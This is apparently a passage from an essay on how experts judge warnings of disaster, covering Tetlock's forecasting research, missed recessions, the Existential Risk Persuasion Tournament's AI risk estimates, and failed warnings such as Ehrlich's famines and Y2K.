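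The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which had no stake in the original dispute, reached a similar verdict in March 2026. Its *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* calls Britain's early guidance on infection control flawed because it did not properly consider airborne spread. The Inquiry recommends in *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems in the 4 nations* that future guidance cover every plausible route until there is enough evidence to rule it out. This would reverse Chapin's burden of proof. Precaution has drawbacks, though. Whitty points out that classing a disease as high-consequence, as Britain did with Covid-19 until 19 March, uses up scarce specialist beds and can make patients harder to treat.

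### Accepting a general risk but not a particular one

The people who saw the danger were also experts. Woolhouse, Farrar and Ferguson were leading epidemiologists, and the people who challenged the WHO specialised in aerosols. In both disputes, most of those who were wrong accepted the general danger. In the first, they expected a pandemic one day but doubted that this outbreak would become one. In the second, they knew that tuberculosis and measles spread through the air but wanted exceptional proof for each further disease.

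If one alarming outbreak in fifty becomes a pandemic, an expert can doubt that any particular outbreak will become one and still believe, without contradiction, that a pandemic is coming. The mistake is to keep using the old odds after new evidence arrives. Suppose that every outbreak that becomes a pandemic spreads steadily from person to person in its first weeks, and that only one in twenty of the others does. Once experts see such spread, the chance of a pandemic rises from 2 per cent to about 29 per cent. It is also much easier to accept the general risk, which calls for plans and exercises, than to accept that a particular outbreak may require closing schools and borders.

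British planners had also taken too narrow a view of the pandemic threat. Their worst case was an influenza pandemic with up to 820,000 deaths, and they used it for Covid-19 until late February. Whitty thought this was sensible because the figure was higher than later estimates for Covid-19. Woolhouse repeatedly objected that this worst case was not bad enough, and he thought a virus like SARS called for a different response from influenza.

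Having plans could even make officials complacent. The Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and the UK second. In late February President Donald Trump held up the ranking at a press conference and called the risk to Americans "very low", according to Tanne's BMJ report, *Covid-19*. Hallett found that all four British governments had relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was properly prepared.

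## How often events called nearly impossible happen

Scored forecasts can supply a base rate for events that experts consider very unlikely. A researcher asks experts for the probabilities of future events, then checks which ones happened. Unlike case histories such as those of the Shah's fall and the 2008 crisis, the results include the unlikely events that never happened as well as the few that did. The answers are also recorded beforehand, so the experts can't revise them in hindsight.

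### Tetlock's study of political experts

In the best-known study of this kind, Philip Tetlock questioned experts about politics and economics over almost twenty years and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. A typical question offered three possible outcomes. Jason Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or higher. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10, so a rating of 4 meant a 40 per cent chance.

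According to a newspaper review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book, 284 experts made 82,361 predictions. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) gives about 28,000. The smaller figure probably counts each question once, while the larger one counts each outcome separately.

About 15 per cent of the outcomes that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 per cent of those they called sure things did not. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) describes the first group as events experts had declared "impossible or nearly impossible". This wording may be slightly too strong, because an expert who thought an outcome had a 3 per cent chance would probably have written 0 or 1 on a scale of 0 to 10. The group may therefore include outcomes that experts considered unlikely as well as those they considered impossible.

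The experts were badly overconfident, since roughly one in seven of the outcomes they had all but ruled out happened. But their low ratings were still informative. Each question had three possible outcomes, one of which had to happen, so an outcome picked at random would happen a third of the time. The outcomes experts had all but ruled out happened less than half as often.

Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to what happens and low ones to what doesn't. Both are necessary, because a forecaster who gives each of three outcomes a one-in-three chance is perfectly calibrated but has said nothing useful. The average expert did only slightly better than that forecaster and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. The experts did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. Years of experience and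 access to classified information made no difference to accuracy.

Style of thinking did affect accuracy. Tetlock divided forecasters into hedgehogs and foxes, terms he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs, who applied one favourite theory to most questions, did worse than random guessing. Foxes, who combined several sources and often said "maybe", did better than chance and sometimes beat the simple rule. When events surprised them, foxes changed their opinions by about 59 per cent of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by about 19 per cent. Gardner and Tetlock add that hedgehogs were far more likely to call something "certain" or "impossible".

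Political experts who flatly called an event impossible therefore tended to be weaker forecasters. This doesn't apply to physics, where far more things really are impossible than in politics.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues confirm that specialists in Tetlock's study struggled to outdo experts from other fields and had trouble beating simple extrapolation on changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. But the study did not show that experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, though many people remember it for that claim, and it offered almost no evidence about forecasts more than five years ahead. The paper complains that reviewers eager to expose false expertise "often exaggerated how poorly experts performed". The complaint is fair, though Tetlock shares some of the blame.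 In 2011 he and Gardner described the average expert as "only a bit better" than the chimpanzee, which is easy to shorten to "no better".

### Economists and recessions

Economists publish forecasts every month, so their record doesn't depend on volunteers. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared forecasts of economic growth with the results for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They defined a recession as a year in which a country's output fell. This happened in 153 of the 1,306 cases, or about 12 per cent. For each case they took the average of the private forecasters' predictions in April of the year before:

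| Average forecast in April of the year before | Recession | No recession |
|---|---|---|
| Output will fall | 5 | 8 |
| Output will not fall | 148 | 1,145 |

The forecasters missed 148 of the 153 recessions and raised only eight false alarms. When they predicted growth, a recession followed 11.4 per cent of the time, almost exactly the overall rate, so a growth forecast was almost no help in judging whether a recession was coming. A recession followed five of their thirteen recession forecasts, or 38 per cent. Those forecasts were therefore of some use, but thirteen cases are too few to show how much.

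All five successes came after the global recession had begun. Before then, the forecasters missed all 70 recessions. In January 2008 they expected the US economy to grow by about 3 per cent in 2009, but it shrank by about 3 per cent. The IMF's forecasts were nearly as poor, with 147 recessions missed and 14 false alarms. In a separate count, the economist Andrew Brigden found that since 1988 the IMF had never forecast a recession in a developed economy more than a few months ahead (BNN Bloomberg, 2019).

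However, forecasting growth is not the same as dismissing the possibility of a recession. Forecasters had to give a single figure, and someone who thinks there is a 12 per cent chance of a recession will still consider growth most likely. The table would look much the same if every economist had privately held that reasonable view.

Forecasters' slow reaction to bad news is harder to excuse. They usually began to lower their predictions around the middle of the year before a recession, but by far too little. In October of that year they were still missing 139 of the 153 recessions, and in April of the recession year they were still missing 69. One cut also tended to follow another. If forecasters had taken in all the bad news at once, their next revision would have been as likely to go up as down.

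Forecasters were just as slow to recognise booms. An and colleagues take this as some evidence that the problem comes more from forecasters' information and models, which make any large departure from normal hard to predict, than from a fear of being the only one to predict bad news.

### Forecasts of Covid-19 in April 2020

By April 2020 the pandemic was under way, but people could still misjudge its size. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public, almost all between 7 and 12 April. For each of four questions about the state of the pandemic at the end of the year, participants gave a best estimate and a range they thought had a 75 per cent chance of containing the true figure.

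| By 31 December 2020 | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts whose range held it | Public whose range held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% | 20% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.6 | 42% | 10% |

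If the experts had been well calibrated, about 75 per cent of their ranges would have contained the outcome, but fewer than 60 per cent did on every question. The typical expert expected fewer than half the deaths that occurred. Yet the experts were more accurate than the public on all four questions, and they also did better than the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test.

The survey may be weak evidence about the scientists who advised the government, because Recchia and colleagues recruited their experts through social media, and only 19 of the 140 were epidemiologists. Participants also had to guess what the government would do later in the year, which affected the number of deaths. Only the death count was official, and the researchers calculated the other three outcomes from another team's estimates of how deadly the virus was.

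Experts don't always err on the low side. Recchia and colleagues mention a review of published forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which only 37 per cent of predictions came within 50 per cent of the actual number of deaths. Seven of the predictions were meant as best cases, and four of those still overestimated the deaths. On Covid-19, *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* describes two studies in which people's combined forecasts beat mathematical models at predicting cases over the next few weeks but did worse than the combined models at predicting deaths.

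### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored a geopolitical forecasting contest. Tetlock's team collected more than a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on about 500 possible events. Some volunteers were much more accurate than the rest, and people with a measured record of such accuracy are now called superforecasters. Most of their successes are on questions that resolve within a year or two.

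From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, to which Tetlock belongs, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity over the rest of the century. The 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters, answered 172 questions on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate and related subjects. They worked alone at first and then in teams, where they wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The tournament paid people for accuracy and good arguments, whereas surveys of AI researchers usually ask for a quick answer.

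The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts made in 2022, so for questions beyond 2030 they asked participants to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would answer, and rewarded those who came closest. This encourages participants to think carefully about other people's views, but it does not test their forecasts against events.

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction. Their definition of catastrophe is narrower than the usual meaning of AI catastrophe in one respect, since it leaves out a permanent loss of control in which most people survive. These are the median estimates for 2100, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and from Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the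 institute:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, where the experts thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Only about 30 AI experts answered these questions. The experts as a whole were not a neutral sample either. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meeting of effective altruists, who were unusually likely to be worried about AI already, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

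Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if both sides were weighing the evidence as probability theory requires. They think it more likely that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, which is easier when the result can't embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

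The superforecasters gave low figures but did not dismiss the risk. In a survey after the tournament, they raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2 per cent to 1 per cent when told to assume that AI able to replace human labour arrives by 2070. Asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share. Rabi had reasoned similarly about Fermi's ten per cent, although the superforecasters' probability was much smaller.

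### What had happened by 2025

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the 172 questions. The institute scored them and published the main results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

AI had advanced faster than either group expected. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and domain experts 8.6 per cent. The other three questions were about language models' scores on the standard tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). Superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3, 7.2 and 20.1 per cent respectively, and experts 21.4, 25 and 43.5 per cent. Across all four questions, superforecasters averaged 9.7 per cent and experts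 24.6 per cent.

The same general improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are better understood as one large surprise than as four. The superforecasters' figures would imply odds of about 32,000 to 1 against all four happening only if the results had been unrelated. Even so, the speed of AI progress surprised people selected for their accuracy, and many estimates of AI risk depend on that speed.

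By contrast, both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress in green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

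The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields. Their forecasts were more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Specialists may simply tend to expect a lot from technology in their own field, so their better AI forecasts don't necessarily show that they see what generalists miss.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the tournament's third percentile. But the individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

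The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule scores well until something important changes, as does an expert who dismisses every warning.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose estimates of extinction risk to trust. It divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the settled questions and found no significant relationship between accuracy and views on any of the long-term risks. The superforecasters' mistakes on AI are a reason to doubt their predictions of AI progress, but the more accurate participants were not systematically more or less worried about extinction.

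More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and domain experts 9 per cent.

### Probabilities too small to score

Tetlock found that 15 per cent of the events experts called nearly impossible happened, but this figure is a poor guide to the chance of an AI catastrophe. His experts were mostly choosing among ordinary outcomes, such as slow, medium or fast growth. A researcher can write thousands of such questions and have most of the answers within five years. Each question was certain to produce one of its three outcomes, whereas most of the catastrophes that people can imagine never happen.

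Forecasts of small probabilities also take a very long time to score. Suppose experts give a chance of 1 in 1,000 to each of 500 unrelated disasters. If they are right, the probability that none of the disasters happens is about 61 per cent. If the true chance is five times higher, that probability is still about 8 per cent, so even 500 cases without a disaster would not fully rule out an error that large. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for human extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million, and the experts' was one in 5,000. No record of past forecasts could show which of these is better calibrated.

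People are also unsure what such numbers mean. When the organisers asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as "1 in" some number, the estimates were about a million times lower than when they asked for percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, because the experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this on them when he wrote.

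Forecasters can't build a track record on artificial general intelligence itself, so *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes frequent contests in predicting AI milestones six to 24 months away. Judging by the 2022 tournament, finding out who predicts milestones well might not show whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

Tetlock and colleagues studied forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997, for up to 25 years ahead, about national borders and which countries would have nuclear weapons, both of which change slowly. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get the bomb, but not at predicting which borders would move. The study was small, and its forecasters had little time to think, but it is some evidence that expertise can help with forecasts decades ahead.

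It also shows how a small risk grows over time. If the chance of an event is f each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1 per cent chance of nuclear war each year becomes a 63 per cent chance over a century. People tend to underestimate how fast such risks accumulate, and some give the yearly figure as the risk for the whole period. An expert who calls a disaster very unlikely without giving a period could mean in any one year or over a century.

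Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the same forecasts as if certain events had gone differently. Assuming that Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022 increased the specialists' advantage, while assuming that a nuclear war had occurred eliminated it. Changing the outcome of one event was therefore enough to change whether the specialists looked more skilled.

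## Warnings that turned out to be wrong

People who warn of disaster seldom give probabilities that anyone can score, but some give dates. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois fitted a formula to estimates of the world's population over two thousand years. The formula predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) revisited the forecast a month before that date. The formula was fairly accurate for forty years, giving 6.9 billion people for 2000, when there were 6.1 billion. By 2020 it was far too high, giving about 27 billion when there were 7.8 billion, because families had been having fewer children.

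### Paul Ehrlich's famines

The best-known failed warning about population came from Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies. In a 1967 article quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026*, he predicted "vast famines" around the world sometime between 1970 and 1985. In his 1968 book *The Population Bomb*, he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

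Famines in the 1970s killed a few million people, and the world's death rate fell by roughly a fifth between 1968 and 1985. Famine deaths later fell to 1.1 million in the 2010s, according to Our World in Data figures cited in *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026), a Genetic Literacy Project article hostile to Ehrlich.

Ehrlich had reasons to fear famine. One in China had killed tens of millions of people around 1960, and India had needed huge shipments of American grain after its monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966. But farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting new wheat varieties with far higher yields, and in 1968 India's wheat harvest beat its previous record by about a third. Ehrlich had the population figures right but underestimated how much food farmers could grow.

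Because the forecast had a deadline, some of Ehrlich's defenders are wrong to call it premature. The World Hunger Education Service's *Paul Ehrlich, Who Warned of Famines, Passes Away* objects that obituaries ignored the hundreds of millions of people whom famine has affected in recent decades. Hunger on that scale is serious, but Ehrlich predicted deaths. His defenders also can't argue that his warning led people to prevent the famines, because he had said that no programme could.

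Ehrlich had a large audience. Stanford Magazine's *Biologist Who Warned About Population Growth* reports that the book sold 3 million copies and that he appeared on *The Tonight Show* about 20 times. His fame made the mistake more harmful. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, criticises a scientific journal for praising him as a visionary without mentioning that he wanted the United States to help India sterilise men by force.

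### The Year 2000 fault and self-defeating warnings

Many old computer programs stored years as two digits to save memory. In 1999 such a program could work out the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 99. In 2000 it would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. Programmers spent more than a decade finding and correcting these faults. Common estimates put the worldwide cost at $300 billion or more. The United States and Russia worked together to keep a faulty early-warning system from setting off a nuclear war. Meanwhile, some people predicted that planes would fall from the sky and power grids would fail.

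There were few serious failures in the new year. One of the worst was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer got pregnant women's ages wrong and more than 150 of them received incorrect Down's syndrome screening results.

Sceptics point out that Italy and South Korea started their Y2K repairs late, spent much less than the United States, and had little more trouble. This suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. But countries that started late could use corrected software from abroad, and many of them depended less on old programs written for a single bank or ministry. The fault was real, since some programs failed when programmers set a computer's clock forward. Nobody knows how far the failures would have spread if nobody had fixed the software, though planes were never likely to crash.

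A self-defeating warning fails to come true because people believed it and acted on it. It is hard to distinguish from a false alarm by looking at the outcome. Suppose the chance of a widespread Y2K breakdown was 50 per cent without repairs and 2 per cent with them. A quiet New Year was then 98 per cent likely after the repairs, and it was certain if the warning was groundless. These figures are so close that the quiet New Year is almost no evidence either way. What happened to systems that nobody repaired is much better evidence.

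Anyone whose warning did not come true can claim to have prevented the disaster. To support that claim, they have to name the precaution, show that people took it, and explain how it worked. Supporters of the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals can do this, because scientists have measured those chemicals declining in the atmosphere.

### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

Critics of environmental and health regulation have compiled long lists of scares they consider needless. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, 2013), a chapter published by the European Environment Agency, checked 88 of these cases. It used the definition from *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), which counts a case as a false alarm only if regulators acted against a suspected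 risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner took high confidence to mean 67 per cent or more, and relied where possible on reviews by international scientific bodies.

Only four cases passed:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it wrongly expected a crop disease, southern corn leaf blight, to return.
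- In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977 it required warning labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that it believed could cause cancer.
- For years, US regulators were reluctant to allow companies to kill germs in food with radiation.

About a third of the 88 were real dangers, and the evidence on another third was still uncertain or disputed. The rest included scares that regulators had never acted on and cases where critics had looked at only one of several risks.

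The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can follow from a reasonable decision. In January 1976 a new influenza virus made 12 soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and specialists believed that every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford committed $135 million to vaccines. About 40 million Americans were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came, and a few hundred people developed a nerve disease that doctors linked to the vaccine.

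The previous influenza pandemic, in 1968, cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, then, ignoring side effects, the programme was worth its price as long as the chance of a pandemic was above 7 per cent. But one adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought distribution would then take too long, as it had in 1957. With hindsight, storing the vaccine would have avoided most of the harm.

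Four out of 88 is low partly because Hansen and Tickner define false alarms narrowly. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and frightened parents in Britain stopped having their children vaccinated, but it doesn't count because health agencies never restricted the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner also class acid rain as a real danger because it damaged some sensitive mountain forests, even though a US government assessment had found no known harm to most forests. Some of the cases they called uncertain may since have become false alarms too. For example, they left open whether mobile phones cause brain cancer, and a review for the WHO found no link in 2024.

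The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Most of the 88 came from four works by people who had collected alleged scares, so the review shows how often those allegations held up. It can't show what share of all warnings are false, because nobody sampled from all warnings. Hansen and Tickner nevertheless conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with dangers that regulators missed. Their other evidence is that the agency's editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution for an earlier volume and received none that were suitable.

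### Forecasters who correctly predict extreme events

People who correctly predict a crash or a disaster often become famous for it. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so a forecaster who weighs all the evidence will seldom predict them, while someone who overreacts to a single striking fact will predict them often and sometimes be right.

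A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose a crisis happens in 5 per cent of years, and compare a cautious forecaster with a bold one over 1,000 yearly forecasts:

| | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Crises correctly predicted | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 5 | 285 |
| Crises missed | 45 | 30 |
| Total errors | 50 | 315 |

Bold forecasters make about six times as many mistakes as cautious ones, but if the two types are equally common, four out of five people who predict a given crisis will be bold. Only about one in fifteen of a bold forecaster's warnings is correct, compared with half of a cautious forecaster's, so a warning is much stronger evidence if it comes from someone who rarely gives one. However, this count of mistakes treats a false alarm and a missed crisis as equally bad. Someone who thought a missed crisis was a hundred times worse might prefer the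 bold forecaster.

Denrell and Fang tested the idea with two laboratory experiments and with the Wall Street Journal's surveys of professional forecasters from 2002 to 2005. They called a forecast or an outcome extreme if it was more than 20 per cent above or below the average prediction. Forecasters who got more of the extreme outcomes right tended to have larger errors overall (correlation 0.53). In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013), Denrell said that the analyst with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, had missed the true figures by 41.5 per cent on average, compared with 17.4 per cent for the others.

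Sung Won Sohn was one of the few forecasters to foresee a rise in inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian company that couldn't make its $250 jeans fast enough to meet demand. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* notes that he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

Some people who foresaw the 2008 crisis later made large mistakes. Nouriel Roubini predicted in January 2009 that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, and in March that the S&P 500 share index would fall below 600. According to Econlib, oil ended the year just under $80 and the index above 1,115. The analyst Meredith Whitney, who had correctly raised the alarm about Citigroup in 2007, predicted in December 2010 that American cities and states would default on hundreds of billions of dollars of bonds within about a year (quoted in InvestmentNews'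 *Meredith Whitney was wrong about munis*, 2018). Investors took their money out and cities had to pay more to borrow, but CNNMoney's *Municipal bond meltdown* puts the defaults in 2011 at less than $1 billion.

These two stories are easy to find because the later forecasts failed so badly, so they illustrate the finding but add little evidence for it. The survey data are also limited, covering only three years of interest rates and inflation. They compare people who repeatedly forecast the same figures, so they are little help in judging a specialist who, like Raghuram Rajan, gives one warning and explains the mechanism behind it.

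### Clarke and Eddy's test

Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy developed the Cassandra coefficient to identify sound warnings before a disaster happens. Its 24 factors fall into four groups: the warning itself, the decision-makers, the person giving the warning, and the critics. The user scores each factor as high, medium, low or absent, according to IBM's summary of their book.

Clarke gives most weight to the person giving the warning. In his interview with Big Think, he describes a typical Cassandra as a recognised expert who works from data, feels personally responsible for raising the alarm and has never predicted a disaster before. This last trait is worth looking for if Denrell and Fang are right. MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings* adds that, according to Clarke, Cassandras give their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong.

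Because Clarke and Eddy worked backwards from disasters, some of their factors may predict whether people will ignore a warning, but not whether it is right. In a reply to Clarke's essay *Cultivating Cassandras* in The Pennsylvania Gazette, one reader pointed out that anyone could predict a severe downturn for every large city in the world and be right about a few.

Asking critics to disprove the data is also a weak test. Clarke told Big Think that critics of James Hansen, a climate scientist who expects a very fast rise in sea level, never called his data wrong but accused him of "making leaps of faith". That objection is legitimate, because correct data can lead to a wrong conclusion, as happened with Ehrlich's population data. Ehrlich was also a respected biologist with a strong sense of duty, so he would have met several of Clarke's criteria in 1968, though he lacked expertise in agriculture.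 Bayesian Investor notes that the book briefly discusses Ehrlich's forecast and the Year 2000 fault, but can't see how its advice would help anyone avoid similar mistakes.

The hazards Clarke and Eddy named are a fairer test, because they didn't know the outcomes when they named them in 2017. The table also includes details from Clarke's talk at MIT and Big Think's *3 Dire Warnings That Could Stop Global Catastrophe*.

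| Hazard named in 2017 | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pandemic disease | Covid-19 appeared within three years |
| AI that writes better software than human programmers | AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but no AI catastrophe has happened |
| Gene editing that creates a caste of superhumans | A Chinese scientist announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, but no such caste exists |
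| Sea-level rise of 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075 | The sea is rising by about 4 millimetres a year |
| Attacks through internet-connected devices | Common, but none has been catastrophic |
| Antibiotic-resistant disease | A continuing problem that kills more than a million people a year |
| Asteroid impact | No serious impact |
| Nuclear proliferation | No additional country has tested a nuclear weapon |

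The pandemic is the one clear success. But there had been four influenza pandemics in the century before 2017, and at that rate the chance of at least one in nine years is about 31 per cent, so no special method was needed to identify this hazard. AI has advanced much as Clarke feared, but the warning of catastrophe remains untested. Most of the other warnings had no deadline, so they can't yet be proved wrong. The exception is sea level, which would have to rise by an average of 12 centimetres a year from now on, about 30 times the present rate, to be 6 metres higher by 2075.

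### Earlier fears about technology

At a conference in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo dismissed fears of extinction from AI by saying that people had once thought the same of everything from trains to electricity. There is little evidence that they did. Some Victorian doctors thought the shaking of a train could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in 1889 feared overhead wires after one of them killed a repairman in public. These were fears of local harm, and the wires were dangerous. In 2008 a man in Hawaii did sue to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. But physicists had examined that possibility and overwhelmingly agreed that the collider was safe, whereas AI researchers have reached no such agreement about AI.

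Ben Landau-Taylor makes a more careful case against prophecies of doom in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay in Palladium. He finds no popular fear during the Industrial Revolution that technology would destroy civilisation, which counts against Guo's version. Such fears began after the First World War. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that aircraft would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later generations expected fallout, famine, the exhaustion of raw materials, pollution or nuclear winter to destroy civilisation.

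Landau-Taylor sees the same pattern each time. Intellectuals correctly show that some process would be catastrophic if it went far enough. They or their followers then claim, on much weaker grounds, that it will soon go that far. Most people lose interest after twenty or thirty years, though no one has refuted the original argument. Ehrlich's forecast fits this pattern well, since a population that grew for ever would eventually run out of food.

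Some of his other examples fit less well. Wealthy countries reduced air and water pollution largely because their governments made industry install filters and treat its waste, as Landau-Taylor himself says, so those warnings may have proved wrong partly because people acted on them. Baldwin was wrong about the end of civilisation but right that aircraft would devastate cities. Because nobody would survive human extinction to record it, such a list could not include a correct prediction of it.

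Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, draws his conclusion about AI directly from a few failed prophecies, including Ehrlich's. He chose them because they failed, much as Clarke and Eddy chose theirs because they came true. He also includes the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 gave humanity about a one in four chance of surviving the century, mainly because of the risk of nuclear war. At those odds, humanity's survival is only modest evidence that Russell was wrong.

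Landau-Taylor is more cautious than Bailey. He thinks AI doesn't seem especially close to destroying civilisation, but he accepts that technology becomes more destructive over time and that each new warning should be judged on its technical merits.

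## Experiments and models of why experts dismiss warnings

Landau-Taylor's advice to judge each warning on its technical merits assumes that experts can do so. Several experiments and models suggest why experts might reject a warning, or keep quiet about one, whatever its merits. Most dealt with grant proposals, investments or a room filling with smoke, so applying them to Rutherford or the Federal Reserve takes some guesswork.

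### A penalty for very new ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied a real grant competition at an American medical school. They invited ideas for research on hormonal diseases and received 150 proposals. They gave 15 randomly chosen proposals to each of 142 researchers at the school. The researchers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or what the other assessors thought.

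A librarian labelled each proposal with terms from the standard index of medical research. Boudreau and colleagues then measured novelty as the share of possible pairs of a proposal's terms that had never appeared together in an earlier paper. After they allowed for topic, the author's record and the way the proposal was written, the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, a large gap given that the standard deviation of all the scores was 2.6 points.

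The penalty came mostly from the most novel fifth of the proposals. Among the least novel, scores rose a little with novelty, so assessors seem to like slightly new ideas and dislike very new ones.

Boudreau and colleagues assigned assessors at random, but they couldn't randomly assign how novel each proposal was. They also estimated the penalty for novelty from only 689 of the 2,130 scores, because they lacked background information on authors from outside the university. They acknowledge that very novel ideas may really be worse on average. Nobody knows which proposals would have worked, so the study can't show that the assessors were wrong.

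Random assignment gives stronger support to another of Boudreau and colleagues' results, that assessors gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field. The closest assessors scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant did. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more faults. If so, a specialist's harsh view of a warning may reflect better knowledge rather than prejudice.

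The novelty penalty fits Szilard's experience best. He proposed a chain reaction a year after the discovery of the neutron, in an element he couldn't name, and Blackett called such ideas fantastic. The penalty doesn't fit the 2008 crisis or Covid-19 nearly as well, because economists knew about banking panics and epidemiologists knew about pandemics.

### Reputational herding

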